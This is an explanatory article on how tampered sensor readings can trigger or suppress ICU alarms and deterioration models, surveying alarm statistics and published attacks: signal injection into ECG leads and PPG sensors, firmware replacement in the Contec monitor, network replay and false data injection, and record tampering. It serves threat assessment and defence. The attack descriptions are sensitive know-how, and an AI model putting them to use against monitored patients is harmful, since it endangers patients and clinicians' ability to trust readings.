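# Manipulated sensor readings and AI alarms in patient monitoring

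## How patient alarms work and what altered readings can do to them

Patient monitoring is the repeated or continuous measurement of vital signs, chiefly heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, so that staff learn quickly when a patient gets worse. In an intensive care unit (ICU), a monitor beside each bed takes these measurements around the clock and sounds an alarm when the readings look dangerous. An alarm model is the rule or machine-learning model that determines from those readings whether to alert staff. Some alarm models compare one reading with a limit, while others use machine learning to combine a hundred or more items from the patient's record.

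All of these alarms depend on accurate readings. Someone who alters a reading between the patient and the alarm model can trigger an alarm for a stable patient or suppress one for a patient in danger. The harm depends on which alarm models receive the altered reading and on how staff treat the alarms they already get, most of which are false or need no action.

### From heartbeat to alarm model

A heartbeat begins as an electrical wave. Electrodes on the chest pick up the voltage, and the monitor draws it as an electrocardiogram (ECG). The contraction of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, appears on the ECG as a sharp spike called the QRS complex. A fraction of a second later, the pulse of blood reaches the fingertip, where a clip called a pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much passes through. This signal is the photoplethysmogram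 (PPG). Its rhythm gives the pulse rate, and the relative absorption of red and infrared light gives the oxygen saturation (SpO2), the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded a month of data from the monitors in five San Francisco ICUs. The data included 240 ECG samples and 60 oximeter waveform samples a second. Each bedside monitor turned the waveforms into numbers such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, compared them with limits, and ran a program that looked for abnormal rhythms. A closed network connected the 77 bedside monitors to central stations, where staff can watch many patients at once. A gateway then passed the data from this network to an external server.

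Current equipment has much the same design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such devices before they go on sale, and the FDA's (2025) clearance of four Philips bedside monitors describes a wired or wireless link to the central station. Nihon Kohden's central station is software on an ordinary commercial computer, according to Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA clearance files. Mindray's equivalent, described in Innolitics' *BeneVision Central Monitoring System*, can send data onward in HL7, a family of message formats that hospital systems, including the electronic patient record, use to exchange information. Some alarm models take their inputs from that record.

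Each step from the sensor to the record loses detail. Several seconds of waveform become one number, and the record commonly keeps only some of those numbers. A model that uses the record therefore can't examine the heartbeat's waveform. An alteration can affect only the steps that come after it. False values inserted between the monitor and the record would mislead the models that use the record but leave the bedside alarm working, while interference at the finger clip would affect every model that uses the oximeter. Whether an attacker could reach either point is a separate question.

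Even without an attacker, genuine readings on this route can end up under the wrong patient's name, where they can mislead as badly as forged ones. Drew and colleagues found that they could not rely on the patient numbers staff had entered in the monitors, so they had to match readings to patients through the hospital's history of bed transfers.

### Three kinds of alarm

The simplest alarm is a fixed threshold. In the San Francisco units, the default settings alerted staff when the heart rate was outside the range of 50 to 130 beats a minute, or saturation was below 90%, for a few seconds. Thresholds are easy to understand, but they work poorly when a reading stays near the limit. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and nobody adjusted the setting. The monitor produced 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms, and about 211 alarms of all kinds an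 hour over six days. For a patient this close to a limit, altering the reading by a few beats a minute could start or stop the alarm.

Rhythm alarms are based on the shape and timing of the waveform. The monitor signals asystole, the absence of a heartbeat, when it detects no QRS complex for about five or six seconds. It signals ventricular tachycardia, a fast and possibly lethal rhythm, when it detects six or more abnormal ventricular beats in a row at a rate of 100 or more. These alarms are accurate only if the monitor detects and classifies beats correctly. In patients whose QRS complexes were unusually small, the program missed beats and raised alarms for pauses that had not happened.

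A deterioration model estimates the risk of a future event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or death. There may be no single limit that a nurse could check by eye. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* describes one such model, an index computed from continuous vital signs in 1,529 patients. The index was at alarm level for 0.5% of the monitored minutes. Other models also use laboratory results, medication orders and medical history, so a false vital sign is one of many influences on the estimate.

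Monitors also raise technical alarms for problems with the equipment, such as a detached electrode or a noisy signal. These matter for tampering because a safety feature can suspend rhythm detection when the signal is noisy. On the monitors in the San Francisco study, a noisy ECG at first produced only a silent text message. If the noise continued, the monitor sounded a warning that it had suspended detection of all abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, and detection stayed off until somebody restored the signal.

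### Where hospitals already use learned models

Most of the clear examples are deterioration models. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a sepsis model from Bayesian Health that uses 115 items from the patient record and updates its prediction within an hour of new data. Dozens of hospitals had already deployed the system, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality*. The FDA compared the model with an earlier learned product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, so the word "first" in the headline of CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* is somewhat overstated. Sepsis ImmunoScore makes a single prediction for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, while Bayesian Health's model covers adult patients throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

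Two older clearances concern deterioration more broadly. AgileMD (2024) announced clearance of eCART, which continuously assesses the risk of death or transfer to intensive care. CLEW Medical received clearance for a second generation of its machine-learning models, as reported in HIT Consultant's *CLEW Medical Scores FDA Clearance for Next-Gen AI-Powered Patient Deterioration Prediction* (2024). The FDA also agreed in advance that CLEW could make certain changes to its system's input data without a new application. Anyone assessing such a product therefore needs its current list of inputs, which may differ from the list at clearance.

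Learned models that recognise heart rhythms are also on the market, but at least two are not intended for ICU alarms. According to labels republished by Innolitics, DeepRhythmAI, a deep-learning program for ECG recordings that the FDA cleared in 2025, is not for use in ECG alarm devices, and VitalRhythm, which analyses the signal from a chest patch, is not for critical care monitoring. The FDA's 2025 summary for the Philips monitors mentions a learned model, the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts low blood pressure, but only as a feature of an Edwards Lifesciences device listed for comparison. It does not describe the monitors' own rhythm alarms as learned. This is weak evidence, since such a summary need not list every algorithm, but it fits the general picture that attacks on learned ECG classifiers are directly relevant to products like DeepRhythmAI and less directly relevant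 to bedside alarms.

Researchers have also built learned filters that try to discard false alarms from existing alarm systems. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 69 publications on computer systems for reducing the burden of alarms. Most aimed at technically false alarms, and a number of them used recordings from a 2015 PhysioNet competition on that problem. Such a filter is an obvious target for manipulation because it determines which alarms staff will not hear.

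### False alarms and missed events

Sensitivity is the share of real events for which the alarm sounded, and the rest are missed events. In the validation study for the Bayesian Health product, 233 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model flagged 185 of them within 24 hours of onset. Its sensitivity was 79.4%, with 48 missed events. The study plan had set a target of a confidence interval entirely above 80%, which the model did not reach. The FDA cleared the product based on the evidence as a whole.

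"False-alarm rate" can mean the share of stays without sepsis that are flagged or the share of flags that are false, so a vendor and a nurse could correctly quote very different rates for the same product. This model flagged 784 of the 7,499 stays without sepsis, or 10.5%. But only 221 of its 1,895 flags came close to the onset of sepsis, so 88.3% of its flags were false.

The gap comes mostly from how rare sepsis was, at about 3% of stays. Write *p* for the share of stays with the event, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the share of event-free stays flagged. The share of flagged stays that are false is then

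*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*).

With *p* = 0.03, *s* = 0.794 and *f* = 0.105, this comes to about 81%. The figure is higher when individual flags are counted, because one stay can produce several flags and a flag at the wrong time counted as false even if the patient did have sepsis. Engineers who test alarm models usually report the share of normal windows (short stretches of recording) that were flagged, while clinical studies of ICU alarms usually report the share of alarms that were false.

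### How often ICU alarms are false

*Machine learning applied to multi-sensor information to reduce false alarm rate* (2019) puts the published range of false alarm rates for ICU monitors at 0.72 to 0.99. This range recurs throughout the literature, but sources define it differently. Chromik and colleagues give the same 72% to 99% as the share of alarms that are either technically false or true but clinically irrelevant. An alarm for a brief dip in saturation that corrects itself is true but clinically irrelevant, because the reading was correct and nobody needed to act. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, likewise apply the range to nonactionable alarms, and cite up to 94% from more recent reviews.

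The share of alarms counted as false can be much lower when "false" is defined more narrowly. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. Fewer than 23% of ICU alarms required intervention, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms*. These figures need not conflict, since a valid alarm may not require action.

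The San Francisco study is more useful here than the ranges, because trained nurse scientists judged each alarm against the recorded signals. They examined 12,671 audible rhythm alarms of six types and found 88.8% false. The share of false alarms was 32.3% for ventricular fibrillation, 67.0% for asystole, 86.8% for ventricular tachycardia and 96.7% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm. One patient with small QRS complexes accounted for 45% of all the alarms examined, which strongly affects the overall figure. The ventricular tachycardia figure is probably more reliable, because those alarms came from 183 patients.

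Studies of this design start from alarms that sounded, so they cannot count events for which no alarm sounded, including any in which the alarm was suppressed.

### Alarm fatigue and harm

The San Francisco monitors sounded 187 audible alarms per bed per day. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports averages between 123 and 157 in four other units. Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness among staff who hear so many alarms. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, describe a "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms wear down staff's trust until they ignore a real one.

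Much of the evidence is self-reported. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 ICU staff in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response. About 18% had experienced an adverse event connected with an alarm. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured response times directly, using 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals, and found a milder effect. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second. For low-severity alarms, an extra 4.8 an hour added one second.

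Averages like these can hide the rare alarm that nobody answers. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death at a prestigious US hospital, where several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before a patient's cardiac arrest and no one on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Why alarm fatigue is dangerous for nurses and patients* cites an FDA count of more than 560 alarm-related deaths in the United States between 2005 and 2008, though that count is not limited to deaths from alarm fatigue. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies of alarm management rarely measured what happened to patients, so it is hard to say whether fewer alarms save lives.

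### Patient, fault or tampering

Suppose the oxygen saturation on a monitor falls from 96% to 84% within a minute. A blocked airway may be cutting off the patient's oxygen. The sensor clip may have slipped, which would make the drop an artefact, a false feature in the signal with an innocent cause. Or somebody may have altered the data while the patient's saturation is still 96%. In all three cases the alarm model receives the number 84, and a threshold of 90% produces the same alarm. A fault or tampering can also keep the reading at 96% when the patient's saturation is actually 84%, in which case the monitor shows a normal reading and no low-saturation alarm sounds.

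Telling the causes of an abnormal reading apart requires information beyond the reading itself. Drew and colleagues describe a case in which six of a patient's seven ECG views showed what looked like ventricular tachycardia. The seventh showed a normal rhythm, the arterial pressure had not changed, and the pulse measured by the oximeter matched the normal rhythm. The patient was probably brushing their teeth. The same movement had corrupted the breathing signal, which gave a rate of 162 breaths a minute, so a single harmless cause can distort two signals at once. The bedside screen normally displayed only two of the seven ECG views, and the clean one was not among them.

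Comparing signals in this way works because toothbrushing cannot produce a matching blood pressure reading. An attacker who controls several signals might be able to alter them together so that they still agree. Often, there are also fewer signals to compare. An arterial pressure waveform was available for only 28% of the alarms that the nurse scientists examined. A patient may also deteriorate while the clip is loose or while someone is tampering with the readings.

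### Creating and suppressing alarms

Researchers distinguish several ways of altering readings. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. An ECG altered this way may look ordinary to a cardiologist. In false data injection, an attacker adds invented values, such as the 84 above, to the readings on their way to the alarm model, or replaces the readings with them. Replay substitutes an earlier genuine recording for the current signal, so that a patient in trouble appears as they were an hour before. The terms overlap, since an attacker can choose injected values to fool a particular model.

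Tampering differs from ordinary error because an attacker chooses the errors. Before clearance, Bayesian Health tested its sepsis model with simulated measurement variability and with missing inputs. Such tests show how a model performs under the errors that hospitals normally produce, but an attacker would look for the errors that affect it most.

An attacker may aim for alarm creation, in which an alarm sounds only because of the altered readings, or alarm suppression, in which an alarm that the true readings would have triggered does not sound. A created alarm calls staff to a stable patient and may prompt treatment that the patient does not need. With suppression, most of the danger comes from losing one of a very small number of alarms. In the San Francisco study, leaving aside one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms marked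 an episode of 30 seconds or more. All 12 were life-threatening, and losing one would not have noticeably changed the monthly total.

The potential harm from a lost sepsis alert is less direct. CIDRAP cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 hospital encounters in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the Bayesian Health system's alerts. Clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference.

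Forged alarms can also lead staff to miss a real event, even if no one is tampering with the readings when it happens. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out that ICU nurses often look after several patients and have to choose between simultaneous alarms, so a forged alarm at one bed can delay the response to a real one at another. Repeated forgeries at the same bed could teach staff to ignore that patient's alarms. Studies of alarm fatigue make this plausible, but they concern accidental false alarms, and the Swedish figures suggest that a few extra alarms would barely slow a whole department. Forged alarms are more likely to cause a missed event by leading staff to change the alarm settings. Drew and colleagues note that clinicians sometimes permanently disable alarms that bother them, and Chromik and colleagues list wrongly adjusted thresholds among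 the effects of fatigue. A nurse who widens a limit to stop a run of forged alarms may leave it wide after the forgeries end.

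## Finding where readings can be altered

An assessment of a monitoring system begins with a list of the places where someone could change a reading before an alarm model uses it. The list is best ordered by the path the data takes, from the patient and sensor through the monitor's software and the network to the gateway or patient record. For each place, the assessor records what access an attacker would need, which signals would change, and whether the bedside screen would still show the correct readings. The screen matters because looking at it is one of the quickest checks a nurse can make.

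| Point of entry | Access needed | Signals that change | Bedside screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and sensor | Contact with the sensor, or a transmitter or light source near it | Usually one | False |
| Monitor's software | A way to change the program on the monitor, remotely or by hand | Any that the monitor measures | Possibly false |
| Network to the central station | A connection to the monitoring network | Any that the monitor sends | True, unless the attacker has disconnected the monitor |
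| Gateway or record | Access to hospital servers or accounts | Any value that the server forwards or stores | True |

Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation has fallen to 84% and an attacker wants it to appear as 96%. If the attacker changes the reading at the sensor, the bedside monitor, the central station and the record all receive 96%, and no low-saturation alarm sounds. If the attacker changes it on the network, the bedside monitor still shows 84% and sounds its alarm, but staff at the central station see 96%. If the attacker changes it in the record, the bedside and central alarms work as usual, and only the models that use the record receive the false value.

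A list for a real ward needs more rows than the table has. The oximeter clip and the ECG leads need separate rows because equipment that disturbs one may not affect the other. A wireless sensor, such as a Bluetooth glucose meter, needs another row for its radio link. The list should also include alarm limits, because lowering a saturation limit from 90% to 80% silences the same alarm as a forged reading of 96% would, while the screen still shows the correct number.

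### The patient and sensor

Encryption can protect a reading once it is digital, but it can't show that the reading was right to begin with. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the measurement itself, in which a sensor turns a physical quantity into a voltage, can't be authenticated. If an attacker adds a false voltage at this step, the monitor digitises it along with the real one, and every later step uses the result as if it were genuine.

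ECG leads are an obvious place to try this. A heartbeat produces only about a millivolt at the skin, so weak interference can drown it, and the wires that carry the signal also pick up electromagnetic energy as an antenna would. Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *Ghost Talk*, used this effect to feed false heartbeats to an ECG machine. If *s*(*t*) is the true signal and *m*(*t*) the injected one, the machine receives

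*s*(*t*) + *m*(*t*).

To cancel the true signal *s*(*t*), the attacker would have to predict it very accurately. It is easier to make *m*(*t*) so much larger that *s*(*t*) barely matters.

The researchers connected the machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm in which the heart pumps almost no blood. They broadcast a signal imitating a steady heartbeat. After a minute or two, the false beats appeared on the printout, and the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute. On a hospital monitor, a falsely normal rate during fibrillation could suppress the alarm for a patient who has minutes to live.

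The set-up favoured the attacker because two of the leads were disconnected and lay within 5 cm of the antenna. The experiment doesn't show how far away an attacker could be if all the leads were attached to a patient. A monitor might also raise a technical alarm for the disconnected leads. The false beats were visible in one lead of the printout, so a clinician who read the others might still have recognised fibrillation.

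Foo Kune and colleagues also tested four implanted heart devices. In open air, their signal stopped all four from pacing at median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres, and it made one of the three defibrillators deliver a shock from as far as 1.67 metres. With the devices fully submerged in salt water, which imitates the body, none stopped pacing. With only the tips of the leads in the water, two devices responded at 5 cm or less. One device implanted in a model body responded at up to 8 cm. The body therefore protects an implant considerably, but it gives much less protection to the leads of a bedside monitor, which lie outside the skin, so an assessor should not apply the salt-water distances to those leads.

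A later experiment injected interference from further away and tested its effect on machine-learning models. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, which is even weaker than the heart's, and some models use it to detect epileptic seizures. Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, put an EEG cap on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat as a scalp does, and injected interference into the cap from 1.04 metres away. They then scaled the recorded interference, added it to a public set of EEG recordings, and ran six seizure detectors on the result.

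All six detectors classified at least 96% of the untouched recordings correctly. With interference in the frequency range of natural brain waves, accuracy fell to between 20% and 67%. Two detectors scored exactly 20%, the same as labelling every recording a seizure, since seizures made up a fifth of the data. Hossen and colleagues warn that such an attack could also hide a real seizure, but most of the errors they observed were false seizures, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that interference can create false alarms than that it can suppress real ones. The researchers measured the 1.04-metre distance using the watermelon, but measured the loss of accuracy on recordings to which they had added interference at a strength they chose. They did not show that the signal at 1.04 metres would have been strong enough to fool a detector connected to a person.

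*SoK*, a review by Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) of more than 80 studies of deliberate electromagnetic interference, found that most attacks required physical access to the target or a position close to it. Researchers often suggest that a stronger amplifier or a better antenna would extend the range, but the review found these claims largely unverified. *Ghost Talk*, for example, calculated a range of more than 50 metres for one type of circuit without filters, while its experiments on microphones worked at one or two metres. *SoK* attributes the short distances mostly to the studies being proofs of concept. A tested distance is therefore the range at which an attack is known to work, and an attacker with better equipment may reach further.

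The review also separates attacks that put a system into a state the attacker chooses from attacks that only disrupt it. It classes all the medical examples, which involve heart devices, EEG electrodes and the thermometers in infant incubators, as disruptive. This fits the EEG result well but the ECG result less well, because Foo Kune and colleagues chose the rate of 66 beats a minute that the machine then reported. Making a monitor display an arbitrary ECG would be much harder. An attacker would usually need to know exactly when the device samples its input, and would probably practise on an identical device first.

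Light can carry a false signal over a greater distance. In *This ain't your dose*, Park, Son and colleagues (2016) attacked two infusion pumps, which deliver fluid or medicine into a vein at a set rate. A sensor in each pump counted falling drops by the dips they caused in an infrared beam. By shining a cheap infrared laser into the sensor, the researchers could hide real drops or imitate false ones. They made one pump deliver as much as 3.33 times the intended amount over ten minutes, and they could also cut its delivery to 0.65 times the intended amount. They could only slow the other pump. The attack needed no contact, and nobody in the room could see the light.

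Park and colleagues fooled a sensor from 12 metres, but they measured the fluid with the laser about 10 cm away, and they note that a narrow beam is hard to aim from a distance. A crude version of the attack set off an alarm on one pump, so the researchers adjusted the light until the drop count looked plausible over time, and no alarm sounded. Safety guidance for such pumps called for an alarm when the measured flow exceeded the setting by more than 10% for over 15 minutes. That rule offers no protection when the attacker controls the sensor that measures the flow. Any alarm model that checks a signal only against itself has the same weakness.

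A pulse oximeter also measures light, using a photoplethysmography (PPG) sensor. In *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that about 82% of the commercial PPG sensors they surveyed can subtract stray light from their measurements, which makes it hard to fool them with a laser or other outside light. The researchers instead manipulated the sensor's own light. They placed a small liquid-crystal panel in front of the sensor and varied how much light passed through it, imitating how blood absorbs more and less light with each heartbeat.

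Their main test concerned atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. They forged both irregular and regular pulses, and a machine-learning detector classified them as intended in up to 96.7% of attempts. The same method could therefore create a false alarm for a healthy person or suppress a real one for a patient. It worked only at a range of 1 to 5 cm, depending on the sensor, with the sensors on a desk. Imitating a particular person's pulse was harder, and the success rate per attempt fell from 93% to 60% when the attacker held the panel by hand instead of fixing it to a stand.

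Wang and colleagues then tried commercial products, including two smartwatches and a medical-grade pulse oximeter. Across the products they forged the heart rate in 90% of attempts, so an attacker with their equipment could hide a dangerous pulse rate. To deceive the oximeter, they put the panel where the patient's finger would normally go, so on a ward the attacker would have to take the clip off the patient. They could not forge oxygen saturation, for example by making 84% read as 96%, because the panel could not alter the red and infrared light separately.

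### The monitor's software

Anyone who can change a monitor's software can alter its readings without touching the sensors. In January 2025 two US agencies warned that this might be possible on the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor made in China that resellers also sell under other names. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had examined three versions of the monitor's firmware, its built-in software. According to CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), all three contained a hidden function that connected to a fixed internet address, downloaded files from it and replaced the monitor's own files with them. The function did not check where the files came from and kept no record of what it had replaced. Public records linked the address to a university with no connection to the manufacturer.

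The CMS8000 measures the ECG, heart rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. Whoever controls its software could in principle alter all six, along with the alarm limits, and show the false values on the monitor's screen. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), the FDA therefore told staff to look for inconsistencies between the displayed vital signs and the patient's actual condition. An attack on a sensor could not affect a whole network of monitors, but the FDA also warned that an attacker might exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time.

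CISA showed that the monitor's firmware would accept replacement files and inferred that someone could use them to take full control of the device, but it did not forge a heartbeat or silence an alarm. It saw the monitor try to connect to the university's address but did not see the address reply. In a test on a simulated network with a fictitious patient, the monitor sent out the patient's details and sensor data as soon as it started. Such a leak is mainly a privacy problem, but it could also help someone forge readings. Replay requires an earlier recording of the patient, and Wang and colleagues needed several seconds of a person's genuine pulse to imitate it.

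The security company Claroty also took the firmware apart, and its *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concludes that the function was most likely an insecure design rather than a backdoor. SecurityWeek reported that the monitor's manual openly lists the address as the one customers should assign to their central management system, which a manufacturer would be unlikely to do if it were hiding a backdoor. CISA had considered whether the function might be an ordinary update mechanism and found that very unlikely, because it lacked the version tracking and integrity checks that updates normally have. The manual seems to be stronger evidence about motive than the missing update features. The entry on a hospital's list is the same under either explanation, since Claroty agrees that the design puts users and hospital networks at great risk.

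The repair took several attempts. In December 2024 Contec sent CISA a trial version that no longer switched on the network connection at startup, but the suspect function remained and still switched it on. A network setting that reads "off" is therefore poor evidence that a device is offline. The FDA first advised users to unplug the network cable and disable any wireless connection, or to stop using the monitor if the ward depended on remote viewing. In July 2025 it announced a patch that removes networking from the monitor. The patch closes the remote route, but a ward that installs it can no longer see those patients at a central station, and the sensors remain as exposed as before.

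### The network between monitor and central station

The clearest demonstration of falsified vital signs is *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds*, published in 2018 by the security company McAfee. McAfee's researchers bought a bedside monitor and a matching central station on eBay. Both dated from about 2004, but several local hospitals confirmed that they still used the same models. The researchers connected the two devices to a small test network and used an ECG simulator to supply a heartbeat. The monitor sent its readings without encryption, and the central station could not reliably confirm who had sent them.

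McAfee first disconnected the monitor and put a small computer in its place. The computer sent the central station a recording of a normal heartbeat at 80 beats a minute, which the station displayed as live. The method also worked for other vital signs. This replay attack removes the bedside alarm as well as the central one, because the monitor that would have sounded it is no longer connected. Switching the devices caused a short break in the signal. Shaun Nordeck, a doctor who advised McAfee, thought staff would probably not notice, since ECG connections often drop out when patients move or change clothes.

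The researchers then left the real monitor running and changed its readings on the way to the central station, an attack called false data injection. In their videos, the central station showed a heart rate of 180 while the monitor beside the simulated patient still showed the true rate. A nurse watching many patients from the central station would have seen an emergency, even though nothing looked wrong in the room. If an attacker instead sent normal values for a patient in danger, the bedside alarm would still sound, but only people within earshot would know.

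Nordeck's account suggests that staff might not soon notice a discrepancy like this. A brief abnormal rhythm at the central station would normally lead a nurse or technician to page a doctor, who would ask for a printout. The printout comes from the central station, so it would contain the same false rhythm. A separate ECG taken later would look normal, but doctors expect that when an abnormal rhythm comes and goes. After a few such episodes, the patient might receive medication for a condition they did not have. Staff need to check a suspicious reading against a source the attacker could not have reached, such as the monitor in the room or a pulse taken by hand.

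According to McAfee, the attacker would have to be on the same network as the devices, understand how they communicate, and send believable false values. Hospitals often keep monitors on a separate network, which makes the first condition harder to meet. The equipment was also about 14 years old when it was tested. The attack worked on one pair of devices that hospitals were using. This doesn't show that current monitors from other manufacturers have the same flaw, but it is a good reason to ask the maker of any other model for evidence.

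### The gateway and the record

McAfee and CISA did not test the gateway or the patient record, so an assessor has to reason from how the data flows. To alter readings there, an attacker would need access to a server or to an account with permission to edit the record, which insiders may already have. The bedside monitor and the central station would still show the unaltered readings and sound their usual alarms.

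The alarm models at risk here are deterioration models, such as Bayesian Health's sepsis model, which has 115 inputs. Forging these inputs is in one respect easier than forging an ECG, because the record holds mostly single numbers, and an attacker can enter a heart rate of 72 without faking a convincing waveform. False values may also last longer in the record than on a live display, where the next measurement replaces them. They stay in the patient's history, so a model that uses trends may draw on them again hours later.

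An attacker at this point might only need to file one patient's real readings under another patient's name, a mix-up that can also happen by accident. Each reading would be realistic, and the vital signs would agree with one another. A nurse could discover the swap by comparing the record with the bedside screen, but would need a reason to do so.

### What an attacker knows and how many signals they reach

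Researchers usually classify attackers by how much they know about the alarm model. An attacker with no knowledge sends false readings without knowing how the model will respond. An attacker with query access can submit readings, see whether they trigger an alarm, and adjust the next attempt. An attacker with full knowledge has the model itself, including the numerical values it learned in training, and can calculate which change to the readings will have the most effect.

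These grades are of little use for describing attacks on an ordinary threshold alarm. Anyone who knows that a monitor sounds below 90% saturation has full knowledge of that alarm, and the default limits are often in the manual. Query access is also easy to get for equipment that people can buy second-hand, as McAfee did, and test at leisure. It is harder to get for a deterioration model on a hospital's server, where each query might require altering a real patient's record. Full knowledge matters most for adversarial examples, including the heartbeats that researchers have designed to fool a particular ECG classifier and injected through hardware.

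A study can assume detailed knowledge of the alarm model and none of the equipment, or the reverse. Hossen and colleagues knew nothing about the seizure detectors they fooled. McAfee's researchers did not need the details of a learned model either, but they had to work out how the monitor and central station communicated. Wang and colleagues shaped their false pulses to resemble genuine ones and did not tune them to the detector. Anyone who claims that an attack needs "no knowledge" should therefore specify which kind of knowledge they mean.

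Reach describes how many signals the attacker can change, and whether the changes match. For example, a patient in ventricular fibrillation may have ECG leads, a finger clip and a pressure line in an artery. If the attacker forges only the ECG, it may show 66 beats a minute while the clip detects no pulse and the arterial pressure is close to zero. If the attacker forges the signals separately, the ECG may show 66 and the clip 90. In a coordinated attack, all the signals show 66, and each pulse wave follows its heartbeat by a believable fraction of a second. An attacker who can forge just one signal could easily suppress an alarm that requires two signals to indicate danger, but a check for disagreement between signals would detect the forgery.

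Coordinating false readings across several sensors is hard. The ECG responds to electrical interference and the pulse oximeter clip to light, so an attacker would need two kinds of equipment and would have to synchronise them. In the medical studies that Jiang and colleagues reviewed, the attacker manipulated one input at a time. Wang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to deceive several related sensors at once by physical means. They failed to forge even a saturation reading, which would have required coordinating two colours of light in a single clip.

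Their argument does not extend to the rest of the route. All of a patient's signals pass through the monitor's software and usually along one network connection, so an attacker who controls either can change them together. Making invented values agree still takes some medical knowledge, but replaying signals recorded together from the same patient largely avoids this problem because they already agree. This makes replay from the network a more realistic coordinated attack than anything researchers have shown at the bedside. However, the recording may not fit what staff know about the patient now, for example if they have just given a drug that should have slowed the heart.

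### Real incidents and the dispute over likelihood

Hospitals often suffer cyberattacks, but nearly all the reported harm comes from stolen data and lost services. Hodson's *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (2026) lists the usual effects as delayed treatment, cancelled procedures, a return to paper records and ambulances sent elsewhere. The Thai news site posttoday (2026) reports that attackers hit at least ten medical technology companies in 2026, causing system failures, leaks of health data and some disruption to care. Rzeczpospolita's *Nie tylko kradzież danych* (2026) reports that health care accounts for one in five serious cyber incidents in Poland, and that the damage there so far has been leaked data.

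Ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers until someone pays, can endanger monitored patients. If the central station goes dark, nobody there will see an alarm, but staff will know and can send people to the bedsides. Falsified readings leave the screen looking normal, so nobody knows to compensate, and plans for an outage won't help much. An assessor who counts ransomware cases as evidence that attackers falsify vital signs will overestimate how often falsification happens.

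None of these accounts describes a confirmed case of someone falsifying a patient's vital signs outside a test. The FDA said it knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with the Contec flaws, and it kept that statement when it updated its warning in July 2025. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2020 that researchers had openly carried out sensor injection attacks only in laboratories.

In the closest real event, hackers attacked a refrigeration supplier in France in November 2026 and raised the temperature and defrosting thresholds in cold rooms that held blood plasma (Lotz, 2026, *It's not just supermarkets*). Alarms exposed the changes before the plasma spoiled. The hackers altered settings, not readings, and no patient was connected to the equipment. Even so, the case shows that somebody was willing to interfere with the safety limits of medical supplies, a threat that could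 previously have been dismissed as a laboratory scenario. It also supports protecting alarm limits.

Sceptics have good reasons to call a targeted attack on a patient's readings improbable. An attack on a sensor generally requires someone to stand near the bed with special equipment, and a person who can do that has simpler ways to hurt the patient. An attack through the network requires more skill than ransomware and earns nothing unless the attacker then demands money. Any false reading also has to go unnoticed when the nurse next checks the patient. Claroty's view of the Contec monitors supports the sceptics too, since it attributes the problem to careless engineering rather than a malicious designer.

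The French attack weakens part of this argument, which assumes that the attacker wants to harm a particular person or make money. Lotz reports that France blamed an Iranian military unit for earlier attacks on shop refrigeration but had not publicly said who was behind the later wave. An attacker who wants to cause fear or disruption doesn't need to choose a patient, and would prefer a flaw that affects a whole network of monitors. Opportunities for attack are also likely to last a long time. Hodson reports that hospitals take an average of 491 days to install critical security updates on equipment, though this figure comes from an announcement by a company developing a remedy.

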